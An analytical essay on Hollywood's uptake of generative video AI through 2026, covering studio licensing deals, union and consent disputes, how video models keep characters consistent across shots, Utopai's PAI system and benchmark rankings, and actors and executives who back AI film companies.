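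The first big deal between a studio and a video AI company came in September 2024. Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, agreed to let the start-up Runway train a custom model on its library of more than 20,000 titles. In Runway's announcement (2024), Lionsgate's vice-chairman, Michael Burns, said he hoped for "capital efficient" ways to make films. The companies said the model would help film-makers before and after the shoot.

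A year later the results were modest. In TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate's Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?*, one person familiar with the deal said Lionsgate's library was too small to create a model, and that even Disney's would be. It was also unclear whether owning a film gave Lionsgate the right to train AI on the faces in it. Burns had boasted that he could turn an action franchise into an anime in three hours. Lionsgate said its AI work was going ahead as planned. Chitwood (2026) reported in *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* that in June 2026 the studio took a stake in Runway and announced AI-generated shorts based on its franchises.

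Disney went further in December 2025, when it agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion. The deal left out actors' faces and voices. It ended about three months later, when OpenAI dropped the Sora app in March 2026, and no money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Both deals had delivered far less after a few months than they promised when announced, but neither suggests that studios had lost interest. By July 2026, AFP was describing a wave of partnerships with start-ups, in an article published by Digital Journal as *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026).

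Some of the angriest arguments of these years were about very small uses of AI. In early 2024 the makers of the horror film *Late Night with the Devil* admitted that they had used AI for three still images, and some viewers called for a boycott. In January 2025 *The Brutalist*, a favourite for the Oscars, was criticised for using AI to alter some vowels in its dialogue.

*The Brutalist* stars Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones as Hungarian Jews who emigrate to America after the war. Its editor, Dávid Jancsó, told the trade site RedShark News that he had used Respeecher's AI software to correct their Hungarian. Jancsó, a native speaker, recorded some of the sounds himself for the software to blend into the actors' lines. Critics asked whether Brody still deserved an acting award. The director, Brady Corbet, replied that both actors had worked for months with a dialect coach, that the software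 had changed only certain sounds in the Hungarian dialogue, and that the performances were their own. Brody won the Oscar for best actor in March 2025.

Corbet's defence seems right on the facts as reported. Sound editors have long cut single syllables from one take into another, and few people would say this makes an actor's performance someone else's. A producer could probably also have made this kind of change without consent under the exceptions in the 2023 actors' contract, although the film was shot too early for that contract to apply. I suspect people were mostly bothered that they had learned about the change from an interview after admiring the performance.

 

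### AI replaces paid work

Perry said he had used AI himself on two recent films to avoid hours in the chair for ageing make-up. He was making those films anyway, so the software probably reduced a make-up artist's hours without creating any new work.

Supporters of AI reply that it lets people make films that would otherwise not exist. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, made this case in July 2025, saying that a shot of a collapsing building in the series *The Eternaut* would have been too expensive to make by ordinary means. The same argument applies to Kazan's script, which had gone unfilmed for thirty years. No carpenter or extra was about to be hired for it, so even a reduced crew means more jobs than there would otherwise have been.

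The reply holds for such projects but not for the whole industry. If a tool is cheap enough to get an otherwise unfilmable script made, studios can also use it on the films they already make. Suppose a studio makes ten films a year with 300 effects workers on each, or 3,000 jobs that each last one film. If AI halves the crew, the studio must make twenty films to provide the same amount of work, and audiences must pay to see twice as many. That could happen if cheaper films attract new audiences, but the technology does not guarantee it.

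### AI uses performers without real consent

The consent clause in the 2023 contract partly answers Sharma's objection. He was right that an actor with little bargaining power could hardly refuse a replica for the film on offer, but his objection is weaker for later films. A producer who wanted to reuse the replica elsewhere had to ask again and negotiate a new payment. The producer could not get that permission at the time of hiring, except from principal actors on planned sets of films such as a trilogy. This prevented the worst outcome, in which an extra who signed once could be used in crowd scenes indefinitely.

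Consent clauses therefore work fairly well for stars, who can turn down a job, and less well for other actors. Enforcement is also weak, because an actor whose replica a studio misused could win money in arbitration, but the contract offered no way to make the studio remove the scene. Nor do the clauses help actors whose work was used to train a synthetic performer, since the contract didn't require their consent for that.

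### AI is trained on unpaid work

In December 2024 the Writers Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, and urged them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. It appealed to the studios because they usually own the scripts. Disney and other studios sued several AI companies in 2025, though they were also defending their own property.

A company can also train a model on footage it has paid for. Moonvalley, an AI company in Los Angeles, released a video model called Marey in July 2025 and said it had trained the model only on licensed or owned material. Film-makers can buy access to Marey, which makes short clips. It is good evidence that a company can build a usable video model without taking other people's work, although outsiders mostly have to trust Moonvalley's account of its data.

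Lionsgate's experience suggests that licensed training is difficult for a single studio and that a developer needs footage from many owners. A licensing deal can also obscure earlier training on unlicensed material. Runway's custom model for Lionsgate was a variant of its main model, and the news site 404 Media had reported in July 2024 that Runway collected thousands of YouTube videos for training without permission. Adding a licensed library to such a model does not pay the people whose videos it was first trained on.

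Actors and writers can still object to a fully licensed model such as Marey, because the licence fee goes to whoever owns the footage, rarely the person on screen. Licensing therefore addresses copyright owners' objections much better than performers'. The 2023 contracts did not resolve this problem. The writers' 2026 contract requires companies to notify the guild when they license scripts for training and to disclose any payment to writers.

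### AI weakens the art

John Rogers, a board member of the Writers Guild of America West, said that AI-generated work "is not creative work", according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*. Better pay or cleaner training data would not resolve that objection.

The usual reply is that people said similar things about computers. Steven Lisberger, who directed *Tron* (1982), has said that the film missed an Oscar nomination for its effects because the Academy thought using computers was cheating. A better example is performance capture, which records an actor's movements and expressions so that artists can build a digital character from them. SAG-AFTRA itself called it a "highly skilled form of performance" that made films like *Avatar* possible. Its history is less reassuring about working conditions, because in July 2023 the studios were still refusing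 to recognise it as work under the main actors' contract. They agreed to do so that autumn, but exempted it from the new rules on replicas.

The comparison works when people decide what the picture should contain and AI helps them produce it, as with the vowels in *The Brutalist*. It works less well when a model determines the content. An effects artist building a temple chooses how worn the steps are, whereas a director using a video model can accept the steps it generates or try again. Cybever's previz-to-video method falls between the two, because people choose the layout and the camera while the model generates the surface detail. Jonathan Yunger, who runs the AI film company Arcana Labs, conceded in 2025 that AI still loses a bit of an actor's performance, which is probably true given that he has every reason to play it down.

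### Refusing AI and setting conditions

People who share these objections can want different things. Justine Bateman, an actor and film-maker who advised SAG-AFTRA on AI during the strike, rejects generative AI in entertainment altogether and said it was about "greed", in Axios' *Justine Bateman says generative AI has no place in entertainment* (2023). Some of the union's members were also unhappy that a ban had never been considered, according to Jacobin's *In SAG-AFTRA Ratification Vote, AI Is the Biggest Source of Contention* (2023).

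The union's leaders accepted AI under conditions. Crabtree-Ireland said that no strike, however long, could have stopped it. Fran Drescher, the union's president, wanted contract wording that later negotiators could build on. The Writers Guild took a similar position when it let its members choose whether to use AI. Members who voted against the actors' contract did not necessarily want AI banned either. Sharma's published complaint was that the conditions were too weak.

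A producer can try to meet some critics' conditions. Ex Machina's promise of "ethical" AI would matter to Sharma if it required actors' consent and they could safely refuse, and to the Writers Guild if the training data were paid for. It would not persuade Bateman, who objects to any use of the technology.

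## Video tools for long scenes in 2026

*Cortés* needs about two hours of the same people in the same city, and no video model can produce anything like that in one go. MiniMax H3, the Chinese model on which Utopai built its newest system, makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds. *CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives 30 seconds as the limit even for Seedance 2.5, a leading commercial model from ByteDance. Anything longer has to be joined together from separate clips, and most of the difficulty is making them match.

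### How a video model makes a clip

MiniMax, the developer of H3, lists 24 frames a second and a short side of 768 pixels as the model's standard output. At those settings, a 15-second widescreen clip has 360 frames of about a million pixels each. Every pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value, so the clip contains more than a billion numbers. A program called an autoencoder therefore compresses the video into a far smaller set of numbers, called latents. Each latent describes a patch of the picture, often over several frames, and a decoder can turn the latents back into video with little visible loss.

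The developers train the model on these compressed clips. They take a real clip, mix random noise into its latents and have a neural network predict how to get the noise out again. Lu and colleagues use a common form of the method. If *Z* stands for the latents of the real clip, *ε* for the noise and *t* for the share of noise, from 0 to 1, the noisy clip is

*Z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*Z* + *tε*

and the network has to predict the difference *ε* − *Z*. Suppose one latent has the value 0.8 and its noise is −0.4. Halfway, at *t* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 gives 0.8 again. Nobody could work out the 0.8 from a single 0.2, but the network processes all the latents together, and training teaches it which combinations occur in real video. The edge of a sail in one frame, for example, limits where that edge can be in the next.

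To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and goes back from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0 in small steps. At each step it uses the network's prediction to remove a little noise. The result resembles the training clips, usually without copying any one of them. Different starting noise gives a different video.

Users steer this process with text, pictures, video and sound. An encoder turns a written request into numbers that the network uses at every step, so "Spanish ship at dawn" makes masts and low light more likely. Pictures work in a similar way. vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running the model, describes two versions of the network. One accepts text, alone or with a first or last frame, and generates the movement. The other accepts reference pictures, video and sound. A request can include up to nine reference images, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open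 model*.

Some models also accept a depth map, which records how far each point in the picture is from the camera, or a camera path, which gives the camera's position and angle in every frame. Their developers train them on clips paired with this information, so the network learns to remove noise in a way that matches the depth map or camera path. A depth map of the causeway into Tenochtitlan can set where the walls stand but not the colour of the stone.

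### Why separately made clips drift

Suppose a film-maker asks a video model twice for "Cortés in a dented helmet and a red cloak, walking along a causeway at dawn". The model starts each clip from different noise. It also fills in whatever the prompt leaves out separately for each clip, such as the shape of Cortés's nose, the side of the dent, the number of towers behind him and the height of the sun. Both clips may look excellent but show different men in different cities.

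A longer description helps only up to a point, because thousands of faces fit any description. Layout is difficult because if the first clip shows the view towards the city and the second shows the view back towards the shore, the first contains no picture of the shore for the second to match.

The DirectorAgent system in *The Script is All You Need* (2026) starts each clip from the end of the last one to keep faces, clothing and layout steady from one scene to the next. This method works less well if Cortés has his back to the camera in the last frame, because the next clip then has no face to copy. Errors can also build up. If his jaw comes out slightly too wide in one clip, the next clip starts from the wider jaw and may widen it again.

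机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), a favourable article about Utopai on a Chinese AI news site, lists typical faults in general video models: characters who gain and lose weight, backgrounds that warp, and light that changes direction as the camera moves.

### How film-makers hold a face and a place steady

The simplest method uses **reference images**. An artist prepares approved pictures of Cortés from several sides, with the dent clearly visible, and attaches them to every request. The network can then copy details that words cannot convey. However, *EM-Vid* (2026) points out that models with fixed references cannot take in what earlier shots have added. If Cortés tears his cloak in shot 12, it will be intact again in shot 13 unless somebody replaces the reference picture.

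With **keyframes**, the film-makers generate a still for every shot, compare the stills side by side and correct them before animating them. This saves money because a bad still is cheaper to replace than a bad clip. But according to *EM-Vid*, such systems usually keep only a few subjects consistent, and the shots exchange little information during animation. If Cortés turns his head, the model has to invent the far side of the helmet separately in each shot.

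**Memory** systems take their references from the film itself. After each shot, *StoryMem* (2025) selects frames, discards blurred ones and stores those that differ enough from what it already has. The torn cloak can therefore enter the memory without an artist's help. The system keeps the earliest frames permanently as anchors and, when the memory is full, deletes the oldest of the rest.

If Cortés first appears as a small figure on a distant ship, every later shot may depend on a few blurred pixels of his face. *GroundShot* (2026) describes a system that generates shots out of story order, so that a good view of a character can come first.

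**3D guidance**, as in Cybever's previz-to-video method, is best at keeping the layout and camera consistent. It does less for faces and costumes, so it also needs references. Utopai's 2026 announcements about PAI emphasize keyframes, references and software agents more than 3D scenes, and it is unclear how much of the older method remains.

An **agent**, a language model that can use other software, manages all this material. It first splits the script into scenes and shots. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such systems, divides the decisions into three kinds: what happens, which shots show it, and how the camera and actors move within a shot. A new camera angle doesn't affect the story or the designs, but a change to the story can spoil several scenes.

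The agent also keeps a record of each shot. The entry for shot 40 might show Cortés on the causeway at dusk, facing the city, with the dent on the left and his cloak torn since shot 12. *VideoMemory* (2026) describes separate stores for characters, props and backgrounds, which the software updates after each shot so that a costume can change while the person stays the same. The CineCrew system, in *Better Call CineCrew* (2026), marks props as locked and notes which shots have to match. It also logs faults so it can regenerate only the shots that went wrong. The record makes the instructions consistent, but the video model may still not follow them.

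### Two tests of long-form methods

Lu and colleagues built CaT-Movie, a system that combines several of these remedies. A language model writes a storyboard, and ordinary code tracks each character's clothes and held objects from shot to shot. The software then looks for the clearest earlier frame of each character since their last costume change and gives it to the video model, with a note naming who and what is in it.

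They tested it on 92 short stories taken from films they had kept out of the training data. Each story had six to twelve shots and lasted a minute at most. They used another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to judge whether a returning character was the same person. If the storyboard planned a new camera set-up between two shots, a match counted only when the video had changed the set-up. Without that rule, a system could score well by repeating the same picture.

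| Method | Planned camera changes made | Returning characters judged the same |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate clips (Wan2.2) | 99.6% | 22.7% |
| Keyframes first (StoryDiffusion) | 82.5% | 30.0% |
| Several shots in one pass (HoloCine) | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| Memory of earlier frames (StoryMem) | 71.9% | 63.1% |
| Storyboard and memory (CaT-Movie) | 97.4% | 65.1% |

The result for separate clips measures the drift problem. HoloCine does better because it generates several shots together, but its advantage mostly disappears between one pass and the next. HoloCine and a similar system passed 62 to 83 per cent of character checks within a pass but only about 30 per cent across passes, even when the character had been absent for less than ten seconds.

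StoryMem's score has a different weakness, because the tool kept characters consistent partly by keeping the same camera position. It repeated the old framing at 114 of the 674 points where the framing was supposed to change. CaT-Movie largely avoided this, but its lead over StoryMem on character consistency was too small to be statistically reliable.

When Lu and colleagues trained a version of CaT-Movie without reference frames, its character score on a smaller set of stories fell from 58 to 29 per cent. The complete system still failed about a third of the character checks in stories of a minute or less. It also made only 47 per cent of the scripted changes within a shot, such as a character putting something down.

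These scores probably understate what the best commercial tools can do. CaT-Movie uses a video model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while H3 has 33 billion. The judge's agreement with the reviewed human answers was also imperfect, at 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two human annotators' original labels, taken together, scored 0.85 against the same answers.

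*REEL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Utopai's case because it tested H3 itself, among other video models. It left H3 unchanged and trained a small language model to manage H3's memory by deciding which earlier pictures to fetch, which missing ones to create and what to keep. In the last stage of training, the reward depended on a run of consecutive shots, so a badly chosen picture could lower the score later on.

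On the *StoryMem* team's existing test of 30 stories and 300 shots, H3's consistency score rose from 0.440 without generated memory to 0.531 with REEL. The score measures how similar the shots look, and Lu and colleagues criticise this measure because repeating a camera angle raises the score. Some of the gain may therefore come from repetition.

Xu and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 300 stories and 2,700 shots, scored by an AI judge. REEL raised H3's overall score from 47.2 to 55.5 out of 100. Compared with a simpler memory modelled on StoryMem, REEL scored lower on consistency (51.9 against 54.7) but higher on changes the story required (41.9 against 35.6). A film about a two-year war needs both, since Cortés must remain recognisable while his armour gets dirtier.

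Both studies support the general design Utopai describes, which adds references, memory and a written record to the video model. Neither tested PAI or Utopai X, and there does not seem to be an independent test of either on a long sequence.

### PAI from March to October 2026

Bolies reports in *Utopai Studios Launches PAI 2.0 Generative Video Platform With Creative Agent* that Utopai introduced PAI in March 2026 with videos of up to one minute. The company said in *Opening the Next Chapter of Cinematic Storytelling* that it had already been using the same model on film and television projects with partner studios.

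An update on 15 April raised the length to three minutes, in 4K, and improved a "Story Agent" meant to preserve continuity across shots, scenes and edits. Advanced Television's *Utopai Studios updates to PAI storytelling AI platform* (2026) also listed multi-shot sequences, repeated rounds of editing and repairs to existing footage. A film-maker could, for example, change an object or the lighting in a shot without generating a whole scene. In the same report, Utopai said it does not train its models on copyrighted material.

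PAI 2.0 came out in June. An agent now helps the user plan, generate and revise, and an "Easy Mode" takes the user from the story through references, a storyboard and clips to a finished timeline. "Pro Mode" opens a workspace called Canvas, where users can edit each of those parts and try alternatives. For each 15-second segment, the system generates "2x2" keyframes, presumably a grid of four stills. It therefore combines at least three of the usual remedies: references, keyframes and an agent that keeps a record.

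TV Technology's *Utopai Studios Launches Pai 2.0, Cinematic Storytelling AI System* reported that the new version offered 4K video with "virtually limitless extension". The system works in 15-second segments, so this most likely means users can keep adding more. They could do that with any video model and an editing program, so the important question is whether the fortieth segment still matches the first. PJ Ace's George Washington short is encouraging, but at three minutes it would need only about twelve segments, and he chose which takes to show.

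Utopai also reported $11 million in annual recurring revenue from PAI, a figure that companies usually calculate by multiplying the latest month's subscription revenue by twelve. Bolies noted that Utopai was aiming PAI at marketing agencies and online creators, whose videos are much shorter than a feature film.

In July, 封面新闻 reported that Zijian He, Utopai's chief scientific officer, saw PAI 2.0's main strength as a model the company had trained itself. That model cannot have been a version of H3, which MiniMax released only on 31 July. Utopai X, the system that attracted attention in October, is a version of H3.

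There is good evidence that Utopai X is built on MiniMax's H3 model. 钛媒体's *谁在捧杀Utopai X？*, a critical article on a Chinese business site, quoted the small print on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which labels the model "Utopai X (based on MiniMax H3)". 机器之心 and ifanr, which both wrote warmly about Utopai, gave the same origin. MiniMax published H3's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in early August, and Utopai trained the model further for film work, a process known as post-training. This costs far less than building a video model from scratch, though 钛媒体 noted that Utopai had not disclosed its computing budget.

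Post-training is a sensible choice for a film company, but some Chinese reports were generous in calling Utopai X "self-developed". Post-training also makes Utopai dependent on other companies' models. If a rival's next model is much better than H3, Utopai will have to repeat at least part of its work on a new base, and 钛媒体 questioned how much of the improvement would carry over.

The change of base model also matters for Utopai's April promise about copyright. The promise covered Utopai's own training, but MiniMax chose the training material for H3. Disney and other studios sued MiniMax in 2025.

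If PAI delivers 4K from Utopai X, some further step has to add detail that H3's standard output lacks, and that step can alter a face or an embroidered sleeve. H3's standard frame has a short side of 768 pixels. A 4K frame in the usual television format has a short side of 2,160 pixels and almost eight times as many pixels in total. A separate module can raise H3's output to 2K, but The Decoder reported that MiniMax had kept this module closed.

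According to ifanr, Utopai X generates the pictures, while PAI breaks the script into scenes and shots and keeps the characters, places, props and approved designs linked to the project. A director is supposed to be able to change the movement in a shot while keeping the composition. Film-makers can compare versions, return to an old one and send the chosen clips to professional editing programs such as Premiere. PAI's record-keeping could therefore help a long film more than slightly better pictures would, but the publicity in October was mostly about the pictures.

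### What a high place in a ranking means

Artificial Analysis ranks video models by votes. Evaluators see two clips made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the one they prefer. The firm converts the results into Elo scores, a rating method from chess. In the standard formula, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons.

At the end of September, Utopai X ranked second for text-to-video with sound, behind Alibaba's Wan 3.0. It had 1150 points, Seedance 2.5 had 1146 and the original H3 had 1136. Under the ranking's formula, a 14-point lead over H3 means viewers would prefer Utopai X about 52 times in 100. According to 机器之心, it beat H3 in seven of ten categories and ranked first among all models in two, physics and matching sound to picture. The post-training seems to have helped, but few viewers would notice the overall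 difference in a single pair of clips.

The stronger claim concerns image-to-video, in which a model animates a still picture, a method more relevant to a film made from keyframes. ifanr's *前迪士尼 AI 高管出任 CPO，Utopai Studios 技术布局再提速* (2026), which reads much like a company announcement, reported that Utopai X ranked first in silent image-to-video in late October. It gave a score of 1155, plus or minus 19, and called the lead large, but did not give the runner-up's score.

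This is plausible but harder to confirm. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a page from October or later, ranks Google's Gemini Omni Flash first for silent video with 1368 points, over 200 more than Utopai X's reported 1155. The page also announces a new version of the ranking with new requests and sharper video. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and Utopai X's probably comes from the new one, where it may well have been first.

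The original H3 led the page's image-to-video ranking with sound, scoring 1140 points. The ranking does not list Utopai X. The next five models were within 15 points of H3, and the margins of error were about as large, so their order could easily change. An earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, put Seedance 2.0 first and H3 second.

Artificial Analysis had H3 and Seedance 2.5 almost level, but on the Chinese SuperCLUE image-to-video test in October, H3 scored 71.5 and Seedance 2.5 scored 64.6. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explained that SuperCLUE gives a zero when a model produces no result, and that Seedance 2.5 lost points because of its limits on showing real people, clip length and content. A viewer comparing finished clips would not see these refusals, but they would be a serious problem for a production that wants to put a living actor into a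 generated city.

The votes on Artificial Analysis also concern one clip at a time. They don't measure whether Cortés has the same face an hour later, how many attempts a good clip took, or whether a director could change Cortés's cloak without changing the street. The ranking is a reasonable first filter for a studio choosing a model, but it doesn't show that a company can make a feature film.

### Four thousand takes

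A 100-minute film consists of 400 segments of 15 seconds. If the director keeps one take in ten, the model has to generate 4,000 takes, which amounts to almost 17 hours of footage to review. The one-in-ten ratio is an assumption. Keeping one take in three would mean 1,200 takes and five hours of footage, while keeping one in thirty would mean 12,000 takes and 50 hours.

The example also assumes that a model generates the whole film. A hybrid production such as *Cortés* starts from filmed performances, but it may still need many attempts to match a generated street to an actor.

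Seventeen hours is not much footage for an ordinary film, but reviewing it takes far longer than watching it once. If one person spends five minutes on each take, comparing it with the neighbouring shots and noting what to change, the work takes 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. That is before a director, an editor and a historical adviser have looked at anything. A segment can also contain several shots, and an otherwise perfect take is useless if the last shot has the dent on the wrong side.

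The computer time is fairly cheap by comparison. Artificial Analysis lists H3 at $4.80 a minute, so all 4,000 takes would cost $4,800. 钛媒体 calculated a retail price of $83.70 a minute for PAI on its entry-level subscription, which would bring the total to $83,700. Utopai presumably doesn't pay its own retail price, but even $83,700 would be small for a feature film. A better model would therefore probably save more in people's time than in computing costs.

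Small risks also add up over a feature. If each of the 400 chosen segments has a 1 per cent chance of containing an unnoticed continuity fault, the film will have four such faults on average. The chance that it has none is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. Audiences forgive most continuity errors in conventional films, but they are less likely to forgive changes in the lead actor's face.

Late decisions create a lot of work for a similar reason. If the director changes the helmet after approving 200 segments, the team has to find and replace every segment that shows it. With a good record in PAI, the team would find them quickly and could reuse the approved camera moves, but people would still have to check the new takes.

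Cecilia Shen's description of the work fits this arithmetic better than the company's advertising does. In the article *Can AI Make a Movie?* on Utopai Studios' site, she answers "You can't" to the question of whether anyone can type a request and get a film. She says that AI, left alone, produces something like "the average of every movie at once". Utopai's projects begin with a script that people write, argue over and rewrite. Artists then draw storyboards by hand while production designers work out the rooms, the light and the objects on a table. An editor cuts the drawings into an animatic, a rough version of the film that shows the rhythm of each scene while changes are still cheap. The software generates frames only after hundreds of such decisions.

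Shen has reasons to stress the human work, since Utopai needs writers and directors to trust it during a dispute about their jobs. But Shen is also playing down what the company's own software can do alone, which makes the account more believable. He, by contrast, said PAI 2.0 should bring about a "Claude Code moment" for video, a reference to Anthropic's programming agent, which can carry out long tasks from short instructions. Programmers can often test whether such an agent's code works, but somebody still has to watch the takes to judge whether Cortés looks frightened at the right moment.

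## Film figures who have joined AI companies and those who object, 2025 and 2026

The day after the announcement, Cooperativa.cl's *Antonio Banderas será Hernán Cortés en una película que usará IA* (2026) described Banderas as joining a trend of celebrities who back films made with AI. The News International went further, writing that he had "already chosen his side". Both descriptions group together people who have done quite different things. Some film figures have founded AI companies or bought a stake in one, while others have licensed their voices or agreed to act in a film that uses the technology. A founder or investor gains whenever another studio adopts the company's tools, but an actor who takes one part may gain nothing from that. As far as the public knows, Banderas has only taken a part.

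### Founders: Natasha Lyonne and Ben Affleck

Natasha Lyonne, the star of *Russian Doll* and *Poker Face*, co-founded the AI studio Asteria with Bryn Mooser. In April 2025 Asteria announced *Uncanny Valley*, her first feature as director, about a teenage girl who loses her grip on reality because of a glitch in a video game. Lyonne wrote the script with Brit Marling, and both will act in it. TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne’s Feature Directorial Debut Will Be a ‘Hybrid’ AI Movie* reported that the film would combine live action with images from Marey, the Moonvalley model trained on licensed or owned footage.

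She gave an artistic reason, saying that AI "can enable bigger visions onscreen", but added that the industry had to deal with artists' rights. She also promised, in an interview quoted by JoBlo's *Uncanny Valley*, that the model would not "omit any department heads or production designers or cinematographers". A film could keep that promise and still hire far fewer people to build and paint what the production designer has drawn.

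Ben Affleck's company, InterPositive, makes tools for film-makers and does not produce films. In *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Netflix's March 2026 announcement of its purchase of the company, Affleck said he had watched the early video models in 2022 and found that they did not understand film-making. He and a small team then filmed their own training material on a soundstage. They trained their first model to deal with common production problems, such as missing shots, backgrounds that need replacing and wrong lighting.

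Affleck said the company had deliberately kept its datasets small and focused on film-making techniques "rather than performances". This is a sensible answer to actors who fear a model will learn to imitate them. How well it answers the complaint about unpaid training is less clear, because Affleck did not say whether his team built the model from scratch or started from someone else's. A soundstage can provide good examples of lighting, but general video models learn from far more footage than a small team could shoot.

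Affleck said he founded the company out of a responsibility to his peers and a wish to protect human judgment, which he said takes decades to build. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) quotes a more practical reason, that the tools remove the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff" that gets in a film-maker's way. Crew members are paid to do much of that work. If software can relight a scene, for example, the director may not need to call the lighting crew back for another day.

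Netflix did not announce the price. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026), citing people familiar with the deal, reported that Netflix had paid somewhat less than $600 million in cash and would pay more if InterPositive met certain targets. TechRadar later gave the price as $587 million, from Netflix's quarterly report. The report does not name the company bought, but it records a cash acquisition of about that size, completed in March, which is very likely the InterPositive deal. The two accounts agree if $600 million was the most the sellers could receive. Affleck's share is unknown.

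Affleck now works for Netflix as a senior adviser, so he had a large financial interest in AI film-making when he said in October that he had used it "for many things" on his new film. His description of the film as "very human" may still be accurate, but he is a less independent source than a director who had only tried the software.

### Investors: Carmelo Anthony and Roland Emmerich

Utopai has investors from sport as well as film. The best known is the retired basketball player Carmelo Anthony, whose investment the company announced on 21 May 2026. Neither side disclosed the amount, but Forbes estimated it at $5 million, which would give Anthony about 0.5 per cent of the company.

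His production company, Creative 7, will also use PAI to make an anime-style property based on his life and career, starting with a series of short videos. Utopai Studios quoted him as saying sport is full of stories that could make good entertainment, but that "bringing those stories to life hasn't always been easy". Another basketball player, James Harden, had already used the system for an animated short about his beard.

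This reason makes more sense for an athlete than for most actors. A famous player has a story and an audience but usually needs a studio to pay for a film. The Ankler reported that Cecilia Shen wants athletes to control the rights to their own stories, and described AI as a way to make something without waiting for a studio's approval. It also called Harden's animation rough. Harden and Anthony can risk a rough first attempt because neither depends on film work for a living.

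Roland Emmerich, who directed *Independence Day*, was an early investor in Utopai, according to Forbes, which does not give the size of his stake. He is also making *Space Nation*, the science-fiction series that Marco Weber took with him to Ex Machina. Utopai remains a co-producer and supplies the technology for a percentage of the profits. Emmerich could therefore profit from the series both as a film-maker and as a Utopai shareholder.

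Executives have been at least as keen as performers. Tom Ryan, a former president of Paramount+, has backed Utopai and Ex Machina. Peter Chernin, a former chairman of Fox, and Michael Ovitz, who co-founded the talent agency CAA, have invested in another AI company, Promise. These investors know how Hollywood spends its money, so their interest is some evidence that the savings could be real. But venture capitalists expect many of their investments to fail, and Forbes noted in May that nobody had yet made a commercially viable feature or full episode with AI.

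### Licensing a voice or a face

Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine made voice deals with the AI audio company ElevenLabs in November 2025. McConaughey, an investor in the company, uses a copy of his voice for a Spanish version of his newsletter. Caine, then 92 and retired from acting, let the company offer his voice to approved customers. The fees are private. Neither deal required the actor to let a film studio generate a new performance.

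A common argument for such licences is that they let actors reach people in other languages. Good Morning America described chatbots with an actor's likeness that could talk to fans around the world, but one interviewee warned that a digital double would not be cheaper than the actor, because the value lies in the individual. If that is right, licensing may bring stars extra income without saving producers much on their fees. Producers have little reason to pay much for a less famous actor's voice when they can choose among many pleasant ones.

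The AI replica of Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave* is a harder case because he could not approve the finished performance. News of the replica came out in March 2026, about a year after his death, and an AI-generated Kilmer appeared at CinemaCon, the cinema owners' trade show, according to IBM. Writer-director Coerte Voorhees has said Kilmer's family supported the use of AI. The terms, including the estate's fee and any right the family had to reject a scene, do not seem to be public.

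Voorhees has a reasonable case that this is what Kilmer wanted. Kilmer had accepted this role, and in 2021 he showed he was open to the technology by working with the company Sonantic on an AI version of his voice, which throat cancer had damaged. But neither is the same as agreeing to let software perform the role for him, and his family's consent is the best available substitute for his own.

### Acting in films that use AI

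The closest parallel to Banderas's case is *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, directed by Doug Liman, who made *The Bourne Identity*. It stars Casey Affleck (Ben's brother), Pete Davidson and Gal Gadot. According to *Hollywood Gets AI-curious*, a newsletter article by massiveflux that draws on reports in TheWrap and the AV Club, the cast performed in what was essentially a large grey box. Liman calls the result "the first fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film". "Fully-generated" is misleading if he means the performances, since the actors gave them in front of a camera.

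Banderas's work on *Cortés* sounds similar, with a live performance inside a generated world. The case for generating the setting is stronger for *Cortés*, because nobody can film in Tenochtitlan. Liman's film is about the inventor of Bitcoin, which dates from 2009, so a crew could presumably have filmed much of it in real offices and streets. Viewers also know what a modern office looks like, so they may notice a badly generated one sooner than a badly generated Aztec temple.

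Lyonne's *Uncanny Valley* is another hybrid, but she has far more say over how it uses AI than someone who only acted in it would, because she is its director, co-writer and star, and a founder of the studio that supplies the technology. Banderas has no known stake in Utopai or Ex Machina, and his contract may or may not give him a say over what the software does to his performance.

An actor can also appear in an AI-assisted film without anyone presenting it as a partnership with AI. David Fincher has used InterPositive's tools on a film starring Brad Pitt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stocktwits' *Netflix To Reportedly Pay Up To $600M For Ben Affleck’s InterPositive*. The tools alter footage already recorded on camera, and few headlines have described Pitt as teaming up with AI. Banderas attracted more such headlines partly because his producers advertise the technology, and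 that publicity doesn't reliably show how much of a film a model has generated.

Stars also have different reasons from founders for taking part. A good role, a respected writer and a fee can be enough. Banderas signed up for a Kazan script about Cortés twenty years ago, before anyone could have made it with generative AI, which suggests that the role attracted him at least as much as the method. He has not explained his decision, so this is a guess.

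### Tilly Norwood

Some of actors' loudest objections to AI came in September 2025, when Eline Van der Velden presented Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, at an industry event during the Zurich Film Festival. Van der Velden runs Particle6 and was launching an "AI talent studio" called Xicoia. She had created the character as an experiment, according to USC's *AI Actors Enter Hollywood*, and agencies were reportedly interested in representing it. Most of the anger was about the idea that an agent might sign a synthetic performer as if it were a human actress.

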